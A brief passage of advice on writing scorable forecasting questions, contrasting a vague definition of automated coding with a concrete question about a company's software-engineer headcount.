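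The most common mistake is probably writing a question too vague to score, such as whether AI will have a big effect on jobs. Specialists do this too. The AI Futures Project defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A reader of the April update asked how anyone would know when this had happened, since no company has to make the choice. For her log, the aide could ask whether a particular company will report fewer software engineers at the end of the year than at the start. Before entering the question, she can show it to a colleague who disagrees with her about AI and see whether they would both accept the same document as the answer.
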